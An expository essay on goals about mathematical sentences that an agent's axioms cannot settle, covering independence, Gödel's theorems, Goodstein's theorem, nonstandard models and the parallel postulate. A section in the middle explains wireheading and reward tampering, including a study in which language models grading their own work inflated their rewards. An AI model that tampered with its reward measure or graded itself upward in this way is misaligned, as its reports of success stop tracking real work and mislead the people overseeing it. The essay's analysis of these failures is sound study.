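# Goals about mathematical statements that an agent's axioms cannot settle

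## Independent sentences and three kinds of goal about them

A sentence is independent of a list of axioms when it can be neither proved nor refuted from that list. The most famous example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the possible sizes of infinite sets of real numbers, which is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics (provided those axioms contain no contradiction). Because the axioms don't rule out an independent sentence, an agent (anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person or a machine) that wants the sentence to be true can add it to the list and then prove it in one line. Whether this achieves the agent's goal depends on what exactly the goal was and on what, if anything, makes a mathematical sentence true. Philosophers of mathematics have long argued about mathematical truth, decision theory deals with what agents want, and researchers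 in artificial intelligence have studied a closely related problem called wireheading.

### Theories, models and a toy example

An axiom is a sentence used as a starting point for reasoning. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a machine could check it line by line. A theory is a set of axioms together with everything provable from them. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. A model of a theory is a structure in which all of its axioms hold.

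Take a small theory, O, about a relation written ≤. It has three axioms:

- If x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z.
- If x ≤ y and y ≤ x, then x and y are the same thing.
- For any x and y, either x ≤ y or y ≤ x.

Any structure in which these hold is an order. Now let S be the sentence "there is a least element", meaning some x with x ≤ y for every y. The natural numbers 0, 1, 2, … are a model of O, and S holds in them because 0 is least. The integers are also a model of O, but S fails there because every integer has another below it. The rules of proof never lead from truths to a falsehood, so a proof of S from O would make S hold in the integers, and a refutation would make it fail in the natural numbers. Neither can exist, so S is independent of O. The argument only exhibits two models, without searching through possible proofs. Kurt Gödel in 1938 and Paul Cohen in 1963 used the same general method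 to show that the continuum hypothesis is independent, though their models were much harder to build.

Independence is always relative to a stated theory. Adding S to O gives the theory O + S, which trivially proves S. If we instead add to O the axioms that there is no least element, no greatest element, and always a further element between any two, the resulting theory refutes S. It also settles every other sentence that can be written using only ≤ and logical vocabulary.

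Nobody worries about whether there is "really" a least element without saying in which order, because O describes what many structures have in common and picks out none of them. *Incompleteness ex machina*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2018), separates such axioms from those proposed for the whole of mathematics, such as ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, the standard system). People ask whether axioms for orders capture the intended examples. With ZFC, many people also want to ask whether it is true. This reflects an old disagreement about the status of axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence and Large Cardinals*, one traditional view holds that axioms need no further justification because they are self-evident, and another that they need none because they define their subject matter. The axioms of O plainly define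 theirs, and much of the dispute about the continuum hypothesis is over whether the axioms of set theory do the same.

### Gödel's theorems, and undecidability by any axioms at all

A long enough list of axioms can settle every sentence about orders, as the added axioms above show, but the same is not true of arithmetic. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as improved by J. Barkley Rosser, applies to any consistent theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a machine can recognise. Every such theory leaves some arithmetical sentence neither provable nor refutable, and the proof shows how to construct one. Adding that sentence as an axiom gives a new theory, to which the theorem applies again. The second theorem is that no consistent theory of this kind (with slightly more arithmetic) proves its own consistency.

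The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that the theorems concern provability in a particular system, and that any sentence unprovable in one system is trivially provable in a system that has it as an axiom. It lists the idea that Gödel found truths nobody can prove as a common misunderstanding. The agent's trick in the opening paragraph was to add such an axiom, which is unsatisfying because adding an axiom gives no reason to believe it.

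Absolute undecidability is a stronger notion than independence. The philosopher Peter Koellner (2009), in *On the Question of Absolute Undecidability*, calls a sentence absolutely undecidable if it is "undecidable relative to any set of axioms that are justified". Gödel's own sentences do not qualify, because anyone with good reason to accept the usual axioms of arithmetic also has good reason to accept that they are consistent, and stronger systems that mathematicians already use prove this. The continuum hypothesis is a better candidate, since moving to stronger systems in the same way does not settle it. Koellner points out that showing a sentence is not absolutely undecidable takes only one justified new axiom that settles it, whereas showing that it is would require knowing in advance everything that could ever count as a justification. In 1939 Gödel thought it very plausible that he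 had an absolutely undecidable sentence of set theory, and he hoped to prove that it was, but he later hoped that there were none.

In *What is Absolute Undecidability?*, the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane doubts that anyone has yet found a meaning of "absolutely undecidable" that supports the conclusions people draw from it. Many who think the continuum hypothesis has no truth value argue from its absolute undecidability, but want to exempt ordinary axioms from the argument. If the phrase means "undecidable by all plausible axioms", the argument assumes its conclusion, because some set theorists find plausible an axiom that proves the hypothesis, while others have defended principles that count against it. If it means "undecidable by the axioms most experts accept", the truth value of a mathematical sentence could depend on how many graduate students one researcher happened to train. Clarke-Doane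 prefers a reading on which a sentence is absolutely undecidable if two agents who were logically omniscient, attentive, sincere and fully competent with the concepts could still disagree about it.

That reading applies to far more sentences than its defenders would like. The evidence that ideal reasoners could disagree about the continuum hypothesis is that excellent mathematicians do. But excellent mathematicians have also rejected ordinary axioms. Hermann Weyl called a basic principle of the calculus false, and Edward Nelson of Princeton rejected mathematical induction, the rule that any property that 0 has, and that passes from each number to the next, belongs to every number. One could reply that Nelson merely used the word "number" differently. Clarke-Doane answers that the same reply would explain away the disagreement over the continuum hypothesis, and that Nelson denied that the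 usual numbers exist. On Clarke-Doane's account, either every mathematical sentence has a truth value and flawless reasoners could be badly wrong about many of them, or hardly any interesting mathematical sentence has one.

The step from actual disagreement to ideal disagreement is shaky. Two able people who differ now might agree after some argument that neither has yet seen, and Clarke-Doane himself allows that this could happen with the continuum hypothesis, where several of the rival positions rest on unproved conjectures. His discussion still shows that we must distinguish undecidability from indeterminacy. A sentence is determinate if it has one truth value, whether or not anyone can find it out. Undecidability, even of the absolute kind, is a fact about what reasoners can establish, so we need a further argument to conclude that an undecidable sentence is indeterminate.

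### Truth goals, proof goals and verdict goals

An agent that "cares about S" could have any of three goals. Each has a simple utility function, which is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome.

- A **truth goal** pays 1 if S is true and 0 otherwise.
- A **proof goal** pays 1 if S is provable from a list of axioms that the goal itself names, and 0 otherwise.
- A **verdict goal** pays 1 if the agent's own evaluation of S, run on whatever axioms the agent then holds, returns "true", and 0 otherwise.

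The proof goal and the verdict goal are easy to confuse, since an agent may well evaluate a sentence by looking for proofs. But a proof goal uses a fixed list of axioms, which stays the same even if the agent later changes its mind, while a verdict goal uses whatever axioms the agent has when it evaluates the sentence.

To see how the goals differ, let S again be "there is a least element". A truth goal about S is meaningful only for a specified order, so suppose it is about either the natural numbers or the integers. The proof goal is about whether S is provable from the axioms of O. The agent's evaluation returns "true" when the agent finds a proof of S from the axioms it holds.

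| Order | Axioms the agent holds | Truth goal | Proof goal | Verdict goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural numbers | O | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural numbers | O + S | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Integers | O | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integers | O + S | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The truth goal depends only on the order, and the verdict goal depends only on the axioms. The proof goal gives 0 in every row because S is independent of O. If it named O + S instead, it would give 1 in every row, including the rows about the integers, where S is false. In the last row, the agent holds a consistent theory but is wrongly sure that the integers have a least element.

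An agent with a truth goal about the integers might try to make S true by adding a new element below all of them. S is true of the result, but the result is a different order, and the integers still have no least element. If the goal had been about a queue of people, which can gain and lose members, adding someone at the front would have been a good way to pursue it.

Hardly anyone would choose a verdict goal deliberately; they tend to arise by accident. A designer who wants a machine to care whether S is true has to write a procedure that the machine can run. That procedure cannot check all the integers, let alone the universe of sets, so it has to rely on axioms. If the designer then lets the machine change those axioms, the machine has a verdict goal, whatever the designer intended.

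### Wireheading

This kind of accident has a well-known counterpart in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a number called its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the reward that the designers intend from the reward that the agent observes. In its running example, the agent pushes objects around a grid, and a computer program calculates its reward as the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. An agent able to rewrite the program could get far more reward than it ever would by moving diamonds. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, has a plainer version in which one tile of the grid lets the agent alter its sensors so that every reward reads as about 10<sup>16</sup>.

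Wireheading is satisfying the measure of a goal by altering the measure instead of achieving the goal. The name goes back to experiments in 1954 in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats, which then stimulated themselves compulsively. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, which is exploiting a reward that captures the designers' purpose badly. Other forms of reward hacking can exploit flaws in the measure without altering it.

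They also give a short proof that tampering maximises reward. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let tampering always yield 1, and let honest work yield at most r on average, with r below 1. Future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step. Tampering for ever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the most that any actions could bring. One step of honest work brings at most r now and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards, so it is worse by at least 1 − r, however patient the agent is. For a verdict goal about S, honest reasoning from O brings no reward, so the margin for changing the axioms is the full 1. Capping the reward does not remove the problem, since the verdict goal's reward is already capped. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports that, in experiments with a capped reward signal, agents still relieved their artificial needs and left the task undone, although solving it would have earned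 the most reward.

Africa and Ting then trained two small language models with different kinds of reward. When a model's reward was the grade it gave its own work, the grades rose towards the maximum. On a summarising task, one of the models reached a reward of about 0.95 with an accuracy of about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 when an outside score set the reward. On that task, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they counted as reward, but also by about 0.55 when they did not affect the reward. Plain overconfidence, rather than wireheading, therefore explains more than half of the gap. The inflation was much smaller where right answers were clear-cut, as in judging whether a film review was positive.

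An agent with a verdict goal resembles a self-grading model, up to a point. The model chooses its grade, and the agent chooses the axioms that fix its verdict. But a summary is good or bad whatever grade it gets, and the definition of wireheading requires something like this quality for the measure to track. There is such a thing for sentences about the integers, but it is not obvious that there is for an independent sentence of set theory, and philosophers of mathematics disagree about this.

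The universe view, a form of Platonism, holds that there is a single universe of sets, which exists independently of what anyone believes. On this view, every sentence of set theory, including the continuum hypothesis, is either true or false in that universe.

Formalism holds that mathematics consists of deriving sentences from axioms by rules. On this view, if a sentence is independent of the axioms in use, there is no further fact about whether it is true.

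The multiverse view holds that there are many universes of sets, all equally real. An independent sentence such as the continuum hypothesis is true in some of them and false in others.

Three questions therefore arise for any agent that cares about a particular sentence. The first is whether there is a fact that the goal is about. The second is whether the agent can affect that fact, as with the queue, or cannot, as with the integers. The third is whether adopting the sentence as an axiom changes the fact, the agent's beliefs about it, or only the output of the agent's evaluation. The third question matters in practice even for someone who denies that there is any fact about the continuum hypothesis. Aaronson observes that such a person still needs axioms whose consequences for ordinary arithmetic are true, so that if the axioms imply that a certain computer program will stop, it does stop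 when run.

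## Goodstein's theorem and the consistency of an agent's own axioms

An agent's axioms can leave open whether a computer program will ever stop, even though a program that stops does so at a definite step that anyone watching would see. For instance, Goodstein's theorem is that a certain process always ends, and the standard axioms for whole numbers don't settle it. An agent's axioms, if consistent, also can't settle whether they are consistent, which amounts to whether a certain search never ends.

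Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, …). It has axioms for adding one, addition and multiplication, and a separate induction axiom for every property that its language can express.

### Goodstein's theorem

The theorem, which Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944, is about sequences of numbers. To build one, write the starting number as a sum of powers of 2, then write the exponents as sums of powers of 2, and continue until no number above 2 appears. In this notation 266, which is 2<sup>8</sup> + 2<sup>3</sup> + 2, becomes 2<sup>2<sup>2+1</sup></sup> + 2<sup>2+1</sup> + 2. Now replace every 2 by a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in the same way with 3 as the base, replace every 3 by a 4, subtract 1, and so on. In *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic*, the logicians Kirby and Paris (1982) give the first steps for 266, which grows to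 about 10<sup>38</sup>, then about 10<sup>616</sup>, then more than 10<sup>10,000</sup>.

The sequence that starts at 3 is short enough to write out. The last column replaces the base with ω, which the proof below uses.

| Step | Base | Number written in that base | Value | Base replaced by ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 + 1 | 3 | ω + 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | ω |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
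| 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From step 2 onwards the number is smaller than the base, so raising the base does nothing and the subtraction wears the number away.

The sequence that starts at 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109. It also reaches 0, but only after 3 × 2<sup>402,653,211</sup> − 3 steps, a number with more than 121 million digits. In base 3, 26 is 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2. Each step raises the base by one and subtracts one from the units. When no units are left, the next step borrows from the place to their left, which refills them to one less than the current base. The sequence is so long because using up those units takes enough steps for the base to double between one borrowing and the next, from 6 to 12, 24, 48 and so on. By the time the squares are gone, the base is 402,653,184, and the remaining value is 402,653,183 times the base plus 402,653,183 units. The base then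 has to double another 402,653,184 times. The value never falls during roughly the first half of the run, so someone who watched it for any practicable time would see no sign that it would end.

Goodstein's proof that every such sequence ends uses infinite ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past the finite. The smallest is ω, and the proof uses expressions built from it, such as ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 or ω<sup>ω</sup>. Comparing two of them starts with the highest power, as with ordinary numerals. Each term of a sequence gets an ordinal by replacing its base with ω, so raising the base doesn't change the ordinal, but subtracting 1 makes it smaller. For the sequence from 4, the ordinals begin ω<sup>ω</sup>, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. If a sequence never reached 0, its ordinals would decrease forever, which is impossible.

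Kirby and Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. There was already reason to suspect that Goodstein's own proof could not be carried out in Peano arithmetic. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen had used the principle of descent for the ordinals it uses to prove Peano arithmetic consistent, which by Gödel's second theorem Peano arithmetic cannot do itself. A proof that avoided ordinals was still possible, but the lengths of Goodstein sequences rule out every proof in Peano arithmetic. There is a list of ever faster-growing functions such that, whenever Peano arithmetic proves that a program stops on every input, some function on the list eventually exceeds the program's output. The lengths of Goodstein sequences outgrow every function on the list. *Goodstein's function* (Caicedo, 2007) works out exactly how fast they grow, and the independence result follows directly.

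Stronger theories prove the theorem. Wikipedia's *Goodstein's theorem* gives as examples second-order arithmetic, which adds sets of numbers to the numbers, and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. Peano arithmetic proves each individual case, including the case of 4. Kirby and Paris add that, for any fixed height, it can prove the theorem for all starting numbers below a tower of exponents of that height. It cannot cover all heights in one proof.

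Suppose an agent reasons only from Peano arithmetic and cares about Goodstein's theorem. A truth goal has value 1 whatever the agent does, because all the sequences do reach 0. A proof goal has value 0 for provability in Peano arithmetic and 1 for provability in ZFC, and the agent cannot change either value. If the agent adopts the theorem as an axiom, the value of its verdict goal goes from 0 to 1. The verdict is correct, although the agent could not have proved the theorem from its original axioms.

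How much credit an agent deserves for adopting Goodstein's theorem as an axiom depends on why it did so. An agent that followed the argument about ordinals had a reason, but one that just liked the sentence was lucky. The negation is also consistent with Peano arithmetic, and if the agent had liked the negation, it could have adopted that just as easily. It would then believe that some starting number gives an endless sequence, while being able to prove for any particular starting number that the sequence ends.

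Kirby and Paris also describe a game in which such a mistake could make an agent miss out on a prize. A hydra is a finite tree, and Hercules cuts off one of its outermost heads each turn. After the cut on turn *n*, the hydra grows *n* copies of the damaged part from the node one step closer to the root. (A head attached directly to the root does not grow back.) Hercules wins when only the root remains, and he always wins, whichever heads he cuts. Kirby and Paris give a simple rule for choosing heads and show that Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it always wins. If someone offered a prize for committing to this rule before seeing the hydra, with a fine if the rule failed, an agent that had adopted "the rule fails against some hydra" might turn down a bet it could not lose.

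### A machine that looks for a contradiction

Let T be a consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a machine can recognise. Con(T) is the sentence that T is consistent. One can express it in arithmetic by assigning a number to every finite text and stating that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from T.

Con(T) can also be stated as a claim about a machine that writes out every string of symbols in order of length, checks whether each is a proof from T, and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. Con(T) is true exactly when the machine never halts. No agent can change whether it halts, since the axioms of T are fixed.

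By Gödel's second theorem, T does not prove Con(T). So adding the axiom "T is inconsistent" to T produces no contradiction. If it did, one could prove Con(T) in T by assuming that T is inconsistent and deriving the contradiction.

So T + "T is inconsistent" is a consistent theory, and it implies that the machine halts. It also contains enough arithmetic to check any finite number of the machine's steps, so for every number n that one can write down, it proves that the machine does not halt within n steps. The agent is therefore certain that the machine halts, but can rule out each specific number of steps. These beliefs never produce a contradiction, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of these results. Logicians call a theory like this ω-inconsistent.

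If an agent wrongly adopts Con(T), the machine searching for a contradiction in T will eventually halt, and the agent can discover its mistake. But if it wrongly adopts "T is inconsistent", the machine will run forever, which fits the agent's belief at every step. Aaronson gives ZFC together with the claim that ZFC is inconsistent as an example of a theory that is consistent but presumably unsound about arithmetic. He says "presumably" because nobody can prove ZFC consistent without assuming at least as much. He also points out that no algorithm can choose infallibly which unproved conjectures to add as axioms, so consistency with everything seen so far is a poor test.

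By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent theory has a model, so there is a structure in which all of T holds and the machine halts. In that structure, the machine cannot halt at step 0, step 1 or any other ordinary-numbered step, because T proves of each one that the machine does not halt there. The structure must therefore contain extra elements, called nonstandard numbers, that are larger than all the ordinary numbers and also count as numbers in the theory.

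A nonstandard number has a next number and a previous one, so it sits on a chain that stretches endlessly in both directions. *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* (2012), a dialogue by the artificial intelligence writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this with the ordinary numbers and one extra chain. A commenter, in *Now how do we get rid of the chain?*, pointed out that full arithmetic needs many more chains. Half of a nonstandard number, rounded to a whole number, is also nonstandard, but too far from the original to be on the same chain. Three quarters of it is on another chain in between. The chains are ordered like the fractions, with another always between any two. For Goodstein's theorem, Kirby and Paris used a model of this sort in which the sequence starting from a tower of 2s of nonstandard height never reaches 0.

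The agent might instead care whether the sentence "my axioms are consistent" is true, where "my axioms" means whatever axioms it holds at the time. It can affect this, because if it starts with contradictory axioms, it can drop some until the contradiction is gone. But adopting Con(T) does not let it prove the sentence. Its axioms are then T + Con(T), whose consistency is a new sentence, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to that theory too.

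The agent could try to get round this by adding the single axiom "my axioms, including this one, are consistent". Self-referring sentences like this can be written in arithmetic. But the resulting theory proves its own consistency, and by the second theorem only an inconsistent theory of this kind can do that. The agent's axioms were consistent before the change and are now contradictory, so it can prove anything from them, including that they are consistent. Its verdict goal now scores 1. A truth goal about the same sentence scored 1 before the change and scores 0 after it. This is a clear case of wireheading, because the agent has improved the measure by destroying the consistency it was supposed to track.

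### Waiting for the machine to stop

An agent that wrongly holds "T is inconsistent" can lose out because of this belief without ever discovering its mistake. Suppose that it may leave a room at any time with one coin, or stay and receive 100 coins when the machine halts, and that it does not mind how long it waits. It can prove from its axioms that the machine will halt, and therefore that staying is worth 100 coins. The machine never halts, so the agent stays forever and gets nothing. An agent that had adopted Con(T) would leave with the one coin.

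Nothing that happens in the room corrects the first agent. It might consider a deadline of, say, a million steps, but it can prove that the machine won't halt by then, so that plan looks worse to it than staying indefinitely.

The agent would avoid this mistake if each step of delay made a coin worth 1% less to it. The prize would then be worth more than one coin only if the machine halted within 458 steps, and the agent can prove that it does not by following the run for that long. It would therefore conclude that staying is worth less than one coin, while still believing that the machine will eventually halt. The false axiom does harm only when the agent's goal puts no limit on how far ahead it looks.

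The same axiom distorts proof goals. Suppose an agent's goal is that some sentence S be provable from T. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, the agent could adopt the axiom "T is inconsistent" and conclude that it has succeeded, whatever S is. But T is consistent, and adopting the axiom adds no proofs to T. If S is independent of T, the goal's value is still 0, because the agent has changed its beliefs about what follows from T's axioms but not the axioms themselves.

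### Which numbers are the numbers?

These examples assume that there is a fact about whether the machine halts. Nonstandard models give some reason to doubt this. If the axioms hold both in structures where the machine halts and in structures where it doesn't, why say that one of these structures contains the actual natural numbers and the others don't?

Inferring that a sentence has no determinate truth value because the axioms don't settle it is no safer for numbers than for sets. *A metasemantic challenge for mathematical determinacy* (Warren and Waxman, 2016) compares two such arguments. The first is that the continuum hypothesis has no determinate truth value, because it is independent of ZFC and a sentence of set theory has a determinate truth value only if ZFC settles it. The second is the same argument about Peano arithmetic and a sentence that Rosser constructed to be independent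 of it. In Warren and Waxman's experience, many people take the first argument seriously and hardly anyone takes the second seriously. Both depend entirely on the premise that truth is just provability from a favoured list of axioms, and that premise needs a defence.

But Warren and Waxman also raise a problem for those who believe arithmetic is determinate. If our number words pick out 0, 1, 2, … and nothing else, something must explain how they do it. Nobody has ever listed all the numbers, and every axiom we state is also true of structures with extra ones.

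The dialogue *Logical Pinpointing* (Yudkowsky, 2012) gives an answer that uses second-order logic. One speaker tries to explain numbers to a logician who claims never to have heard of them. When the speaker says that every number has a successor, the logician imagines two numbers that are each other's successors. The speaker adds rules to forbid this, but the logician produces further chains alongside the one that starts at 0. The logician explains that first-order logic, which makes general claims only about objects, cannot exclude these chains. Second-order logic can also make general claims about properties, so it can state induction as a single axiom that covers every property.

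This axiom covers the property of lying on the chain that starts at 0. Zero has this property, and if a number has it, so does the next. Every number therefore has it, and there are no other chains. The induction axioms of Peano arithmetic are weaker because they cover only the properties that its vocabulary can express, and this one isn't among them. Any two structures that obey the second-order axioms are isomorphic. It follows, as the logician in the dialogue says, that every meaningful statement about numbers is already true or false before anyone adopts it. If a new axiom is true, adding it doesn't change what the axioms imply. On this account, Con(T) has a truth value, and the agent in the room is wrong.

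The economist Steven Landsburg answered within weeks. *Accounting for Numbers* (Landsburg, 2012) accepts that the second-order axioms have a unique model but objects to how Yudkowsky uses this fact. The proof of uniqueness needs a good deal of set theory, so Yudkowsky has explained numbers by taking sets for granted. Landsburg sees no gain in that, because people studied numbers for thousands of years before they studied sets. He also says that "second order logic is not logic", because logic should be a mechanical procedure that works on the form of sentences, and no computer can check second-order proofs.

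That last claim is too strong. A computer can check proofs in any fixed system of rules for second-order logic, but no system of rules that a computer can check yields every second-order consequence. This distinction makes little difference for an agent, because the agent has to reason by some set of rules, and Gödel's theorem applies to whatever it can derive.

The complaint about sets is more serious, as the waiting agent shows. Let T be ZFC, and suppose that the agent has adopted "ZFC is inconsistent". Within its set theory, it can still carry out the usual proof that the second-order axioms have just one model, conclude that its numbers are the only ones, and keep waiting for the machine to halt. Someone outside could object that the agent's collection of "all properties" lacks the property of being an ordinary number, which would reveal the extra chains among its numbers. The agent would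 reply that its collection contains every property. Second-order logic singles out the numbers for someone who already has a determinate notion of "all properties", and that notion is at least as hard to explain as "number".

Landsburg is a Platonist about numbers. He thinks they exist independently of us and that our intuition has direct access to them. His reasons are that this feels right to him after a lifetime of thinking about numbers, that nearly everyone else who does so comes to agree, and that he finds the independent existence of numbers more plausible than that of physical objects. Agreement among mathematicians is weak evidence for this view, because they would agree just as readily if they all shared the same slightly indeterminate concept. Warren and Waxman also argue that abstract objects cannot be essential to explaining what our words mean, because physical events, including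 human speech, have physical explanations. A convinced Platonist will reject that premise, but then has to explain how our intuition has access to numbers.

### Finitude and physical time

In 1998 the philosopher Hartry Field looked to the physical world to explain how the word "finite" could have a determinate meaning. The ordinary numbers are the ones with only finitely many numbers below them, so if "finite" has a determinate meaning, so does "number", and every sentence of arithmetic is true or false. The logician Franzen set out the argument in detail in *Comments on a paper by Hartry Field* (1998). It begins by assuming that time contains arbitrarily long sequences of events with a first and a last member and at least a second between any two, and that all such sequences are finite.

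If that is so, we can explain "there are finitely many Fs" as "the Fs can be paired off with different events in some sequence of this kind". Words such as "event", "earlier" and "second" get their meaning from our dealings with the physical world, and Field takes that meaning to be determinate. Explaining "finite" in these terms can then give it some of the same determinacy.

Suppose the machine takes one step per second. If it halted at a nonstandard step, its start and its halt would be the first and last of infinitely many events at least a second apart. The assumption rules out such sequences, so the machine either halts after an ordinary number of seconds or never halts, and Con(T) is determinate. Field did not think that the argument applied to the typical undecidable sentences of set theory, such as the continuum hypothesis, because pairing things off with events doesn't determine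 which infinite sets exist.

The assumption could be false. If time ends, there may be a longest sequence of events a second apart, and a collection larger than that would wrongly be counted as infinite.

Franzen objects that the assumption itself contains the word "finite". Anyone who thinks "finite" is indeterminate will think the assumption is indeterminate too, however clear "event" and "second" may be. The assumption supports whichever reading of "finite" is used to interpret it, so the argument gives no way to choose among the readings. Franzen did not doubt that "finite" is determinate, but he argued that Field had not explained why.

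In *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"*, Field (1998) granted that he would not convince anyone who already thought "finite" indeterminate. He was writing for people who feel sure that it is determinate but can't see how it could be, since our practice fixes what we mean, and our practice with "finite" seems to consist only of accepting statements that have nonstandard models. His argument offers them a part of our practice that goes beyond accepting statements. Whether that is enough depends on whether events in time can fix the meaning of "finite" without our using the word to describe them. Franzen's objection assumes that they can't. Field's argument requires that they can, but his reply does not argue for this.

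If the assumption about time fails, Field thinks that we must learn to live with a radically indeterminate notion of finitude. That would undo a familiar argument for the truth of Con(T). The argument is that T could refute Con(T) if the machine halted, but T cannot refute Con(T), so the machine doesn't halt at any step, and so Con(T) is true. Field wrote in a further message that, if "natural number" is indeterminate, a general claim may not be determinately true even if every instance about genuine numbers is true. So "the machine never halts" could lack a truth value even if "the machine has not halted at step 1", "at step 2" and so on were all true.

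A faster machine could take half a minute over its first step, a quarter of a minute over the next, and so on, finishing the whole search within a minute and turning on a light if it found a contradiction. Some philosophers of physics think that such machines may be possible. Warren and Waxman (2019), in *Supertasks and arithmetical truth*, argue that even these would not help explain why arithmetic is determinate. The difficulty is that the light settles the question only if the machine has performed exactly one step for each natural number and no others, and the meaning of "natural number" was already in doubt.

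The agent in the room can act well without answering these questions. Suppose Field's fallback is right and "the machine never halts" has no determinate truth value. Then neither a truth goal about Con(T) nor the plan of waiting for as long as it takes has a determinate payoff. But it is still determinate that the machine has not halted by step 458, or by any step the agent could name in advance, so an agent with any deadline should take the coin.

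## The parallel postulate and whether adopting an axiom makes it true

An agent that adopts a false axiom about a machine is wrong about the machine, but geometry seems to allow more freedom. Mathematicians spent some two thousand years trying to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms. Today they assume it for one kind of geometry and deny it for another, and nobody thinks either choice is a mistake. Perhaps, then, adopting an axiom is what makes it true, as some philosophers hold for all of mathematics. If they are right, an agent that wants an independent sentence to be true might be able to make it true just by accepting it.

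### The plane, the disc and the sphere

Under the parallel postulate, if a straight line crosses two others and the interior angles on one side add up to less than 180°, the two lines meet on that side when extended far enough. Given the rest of Euclid's geometry, this is equivalent to the more familiar statement that through any point not on a line there is exactly one line that never meets the first.

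The parallel postulate is independent of Euclid's other axioms. It holds in the ordinary plane, and in 1868 Eugenio Beltrami found models in which it fails but the other axioms hold. One of these models fits inside a circle of radius 1. Let "point" mean a point inside the circle, and let "line" mean a straight chord without its endpoints. Distances stretch towards the edge, so a point drawn at distance *r* from the centre counts as ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)) away, which is 1.47 for *r* = 0.9, 2.65 for 0.99 and 3.80 for 0.999. The edge is infinitely far away, so a line can go on for ever without reaching it.

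One chord passes through the point halfway between the centre and the top of the circle, falling 0.3 for every 1 across to the right. If extended, it would meet the line of the horizontal diameter 1.67 from the centre, outside the circle, so the two never meet inside the model. The vertical diameter crosses both. On its right-hand side, the interior angles are a right angle at the horizontal diameter and less than a right angle at the chord. They add up to less than 180° but the lines don't meet, so the postulate fails. Every chord through the same point with a slope between −½ and ½ also misses the horizontal diameter, which therefore has infinitely many parallels through that point.

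Mathematicians call the geometry of the disc hyperbolic. The disc is a figure in the ordinary plane, so a contradiction in hyperbolic geometry would also be a contradiction in Euclidean geometry.

On a sphere, the natural "lines" are great circles, such as the equator and the meridians. Any two of them meet, so there are no parallels. But the sphere alone doesn't show that the postulate is independent, because other axioms also fail there. For instance, infinitely many great circles join the two poles, while Euclid allows only one line between two points. A triangle formed by the equator and two meridians a quarter-turn apart has three right angles, which add up to 270°. The angles of a triangle add up to 180° in the plane and to less than that in the hyperbolic disc.

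### Which lines?

"I want the parallel postulate to be true" therefore has no definite content until the speaker has chosen a geometry. In *Objectivity and Evaluation*, Clarke-Doane treats the question of whether the postulate is true as misconceived in pure mathematics, because by answering it we would learn only which lines we had been talking about. Even a Platonist can agree, since each geometry is true of its own subject. Clarke-Doane doesn't think all of mathematics works like this. In *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy* he contrasts the postulate with the consistency of arithmetic, about which there seems to be a fact.

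One can also read the postulate as a claim about physical space. The question of whether it is true then presumably has a yes-or-no answer, as Clarke-Doane says, and measurement bears on it. On a sphere of radius *R*, the angles of a triangle add up to more than 180°, and the excess in radians is the triangle's area divided by *R*². For a triangle of 100 square kilometres on the Earth's surface, the excess is about half an arcsecond, so a careful surveyor could detect the curvature without seeing the Earth from outside. A triangle of light rays could reveal curvature in space in a similar way. Because every measurement has a margin of error, a measurement could show that the angles don't add up to 180°, but never that they add up to exactly 180°.

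According to general relativity, matter curves space, so the postulate isn't exactly true near a star. An agent that wanted it to be true of some region could move mass away, which would leave the region more nearly flat.

| What the agent wants | Is there a fact? | Can the agent affect it? | What adopting the postulate does |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the postulate hold in Euclid's plane | Yes, it holds | No | Gives the agent a true belief |
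| That it hold in the hyperbolic disc | Yes, it fails | No | Gives the agent a false belief |
| That it hold in physical space | Presumably | Slightly, by moving matter | Changes the agent's beliefs about space |
| To do its own geometry in Euclid's plane | Yes | Yes | Achieves the goal |

The goal in the last row is a good one, and adopting an axiom is a fine way to achieve it. A draughtsman who prefers Euclid's geometry can just start using it. Adopting an axiom looks harmless in geometry because this is usually the only goal people have there.

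### From geometry as convention to mathematics as convention

The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that even the physical question was partly a matter of choice. He imagined a ball-shaped world, hot in the middle and colder towards its surface, in which everything, including rulers, shrinks as it gets colder. Its inhabitants shrink as they walk outwards, so their steps get shorter and they never reach the surface. If light also bends in a suitable way, all their measurements fit hyperbolic geometry. They could conclude that their space is hyperbolic, or keep Euclid's geometry and say that cold shrinks their rulers. Poincaré held that one geometry could be more convenient than the other, but not truer.

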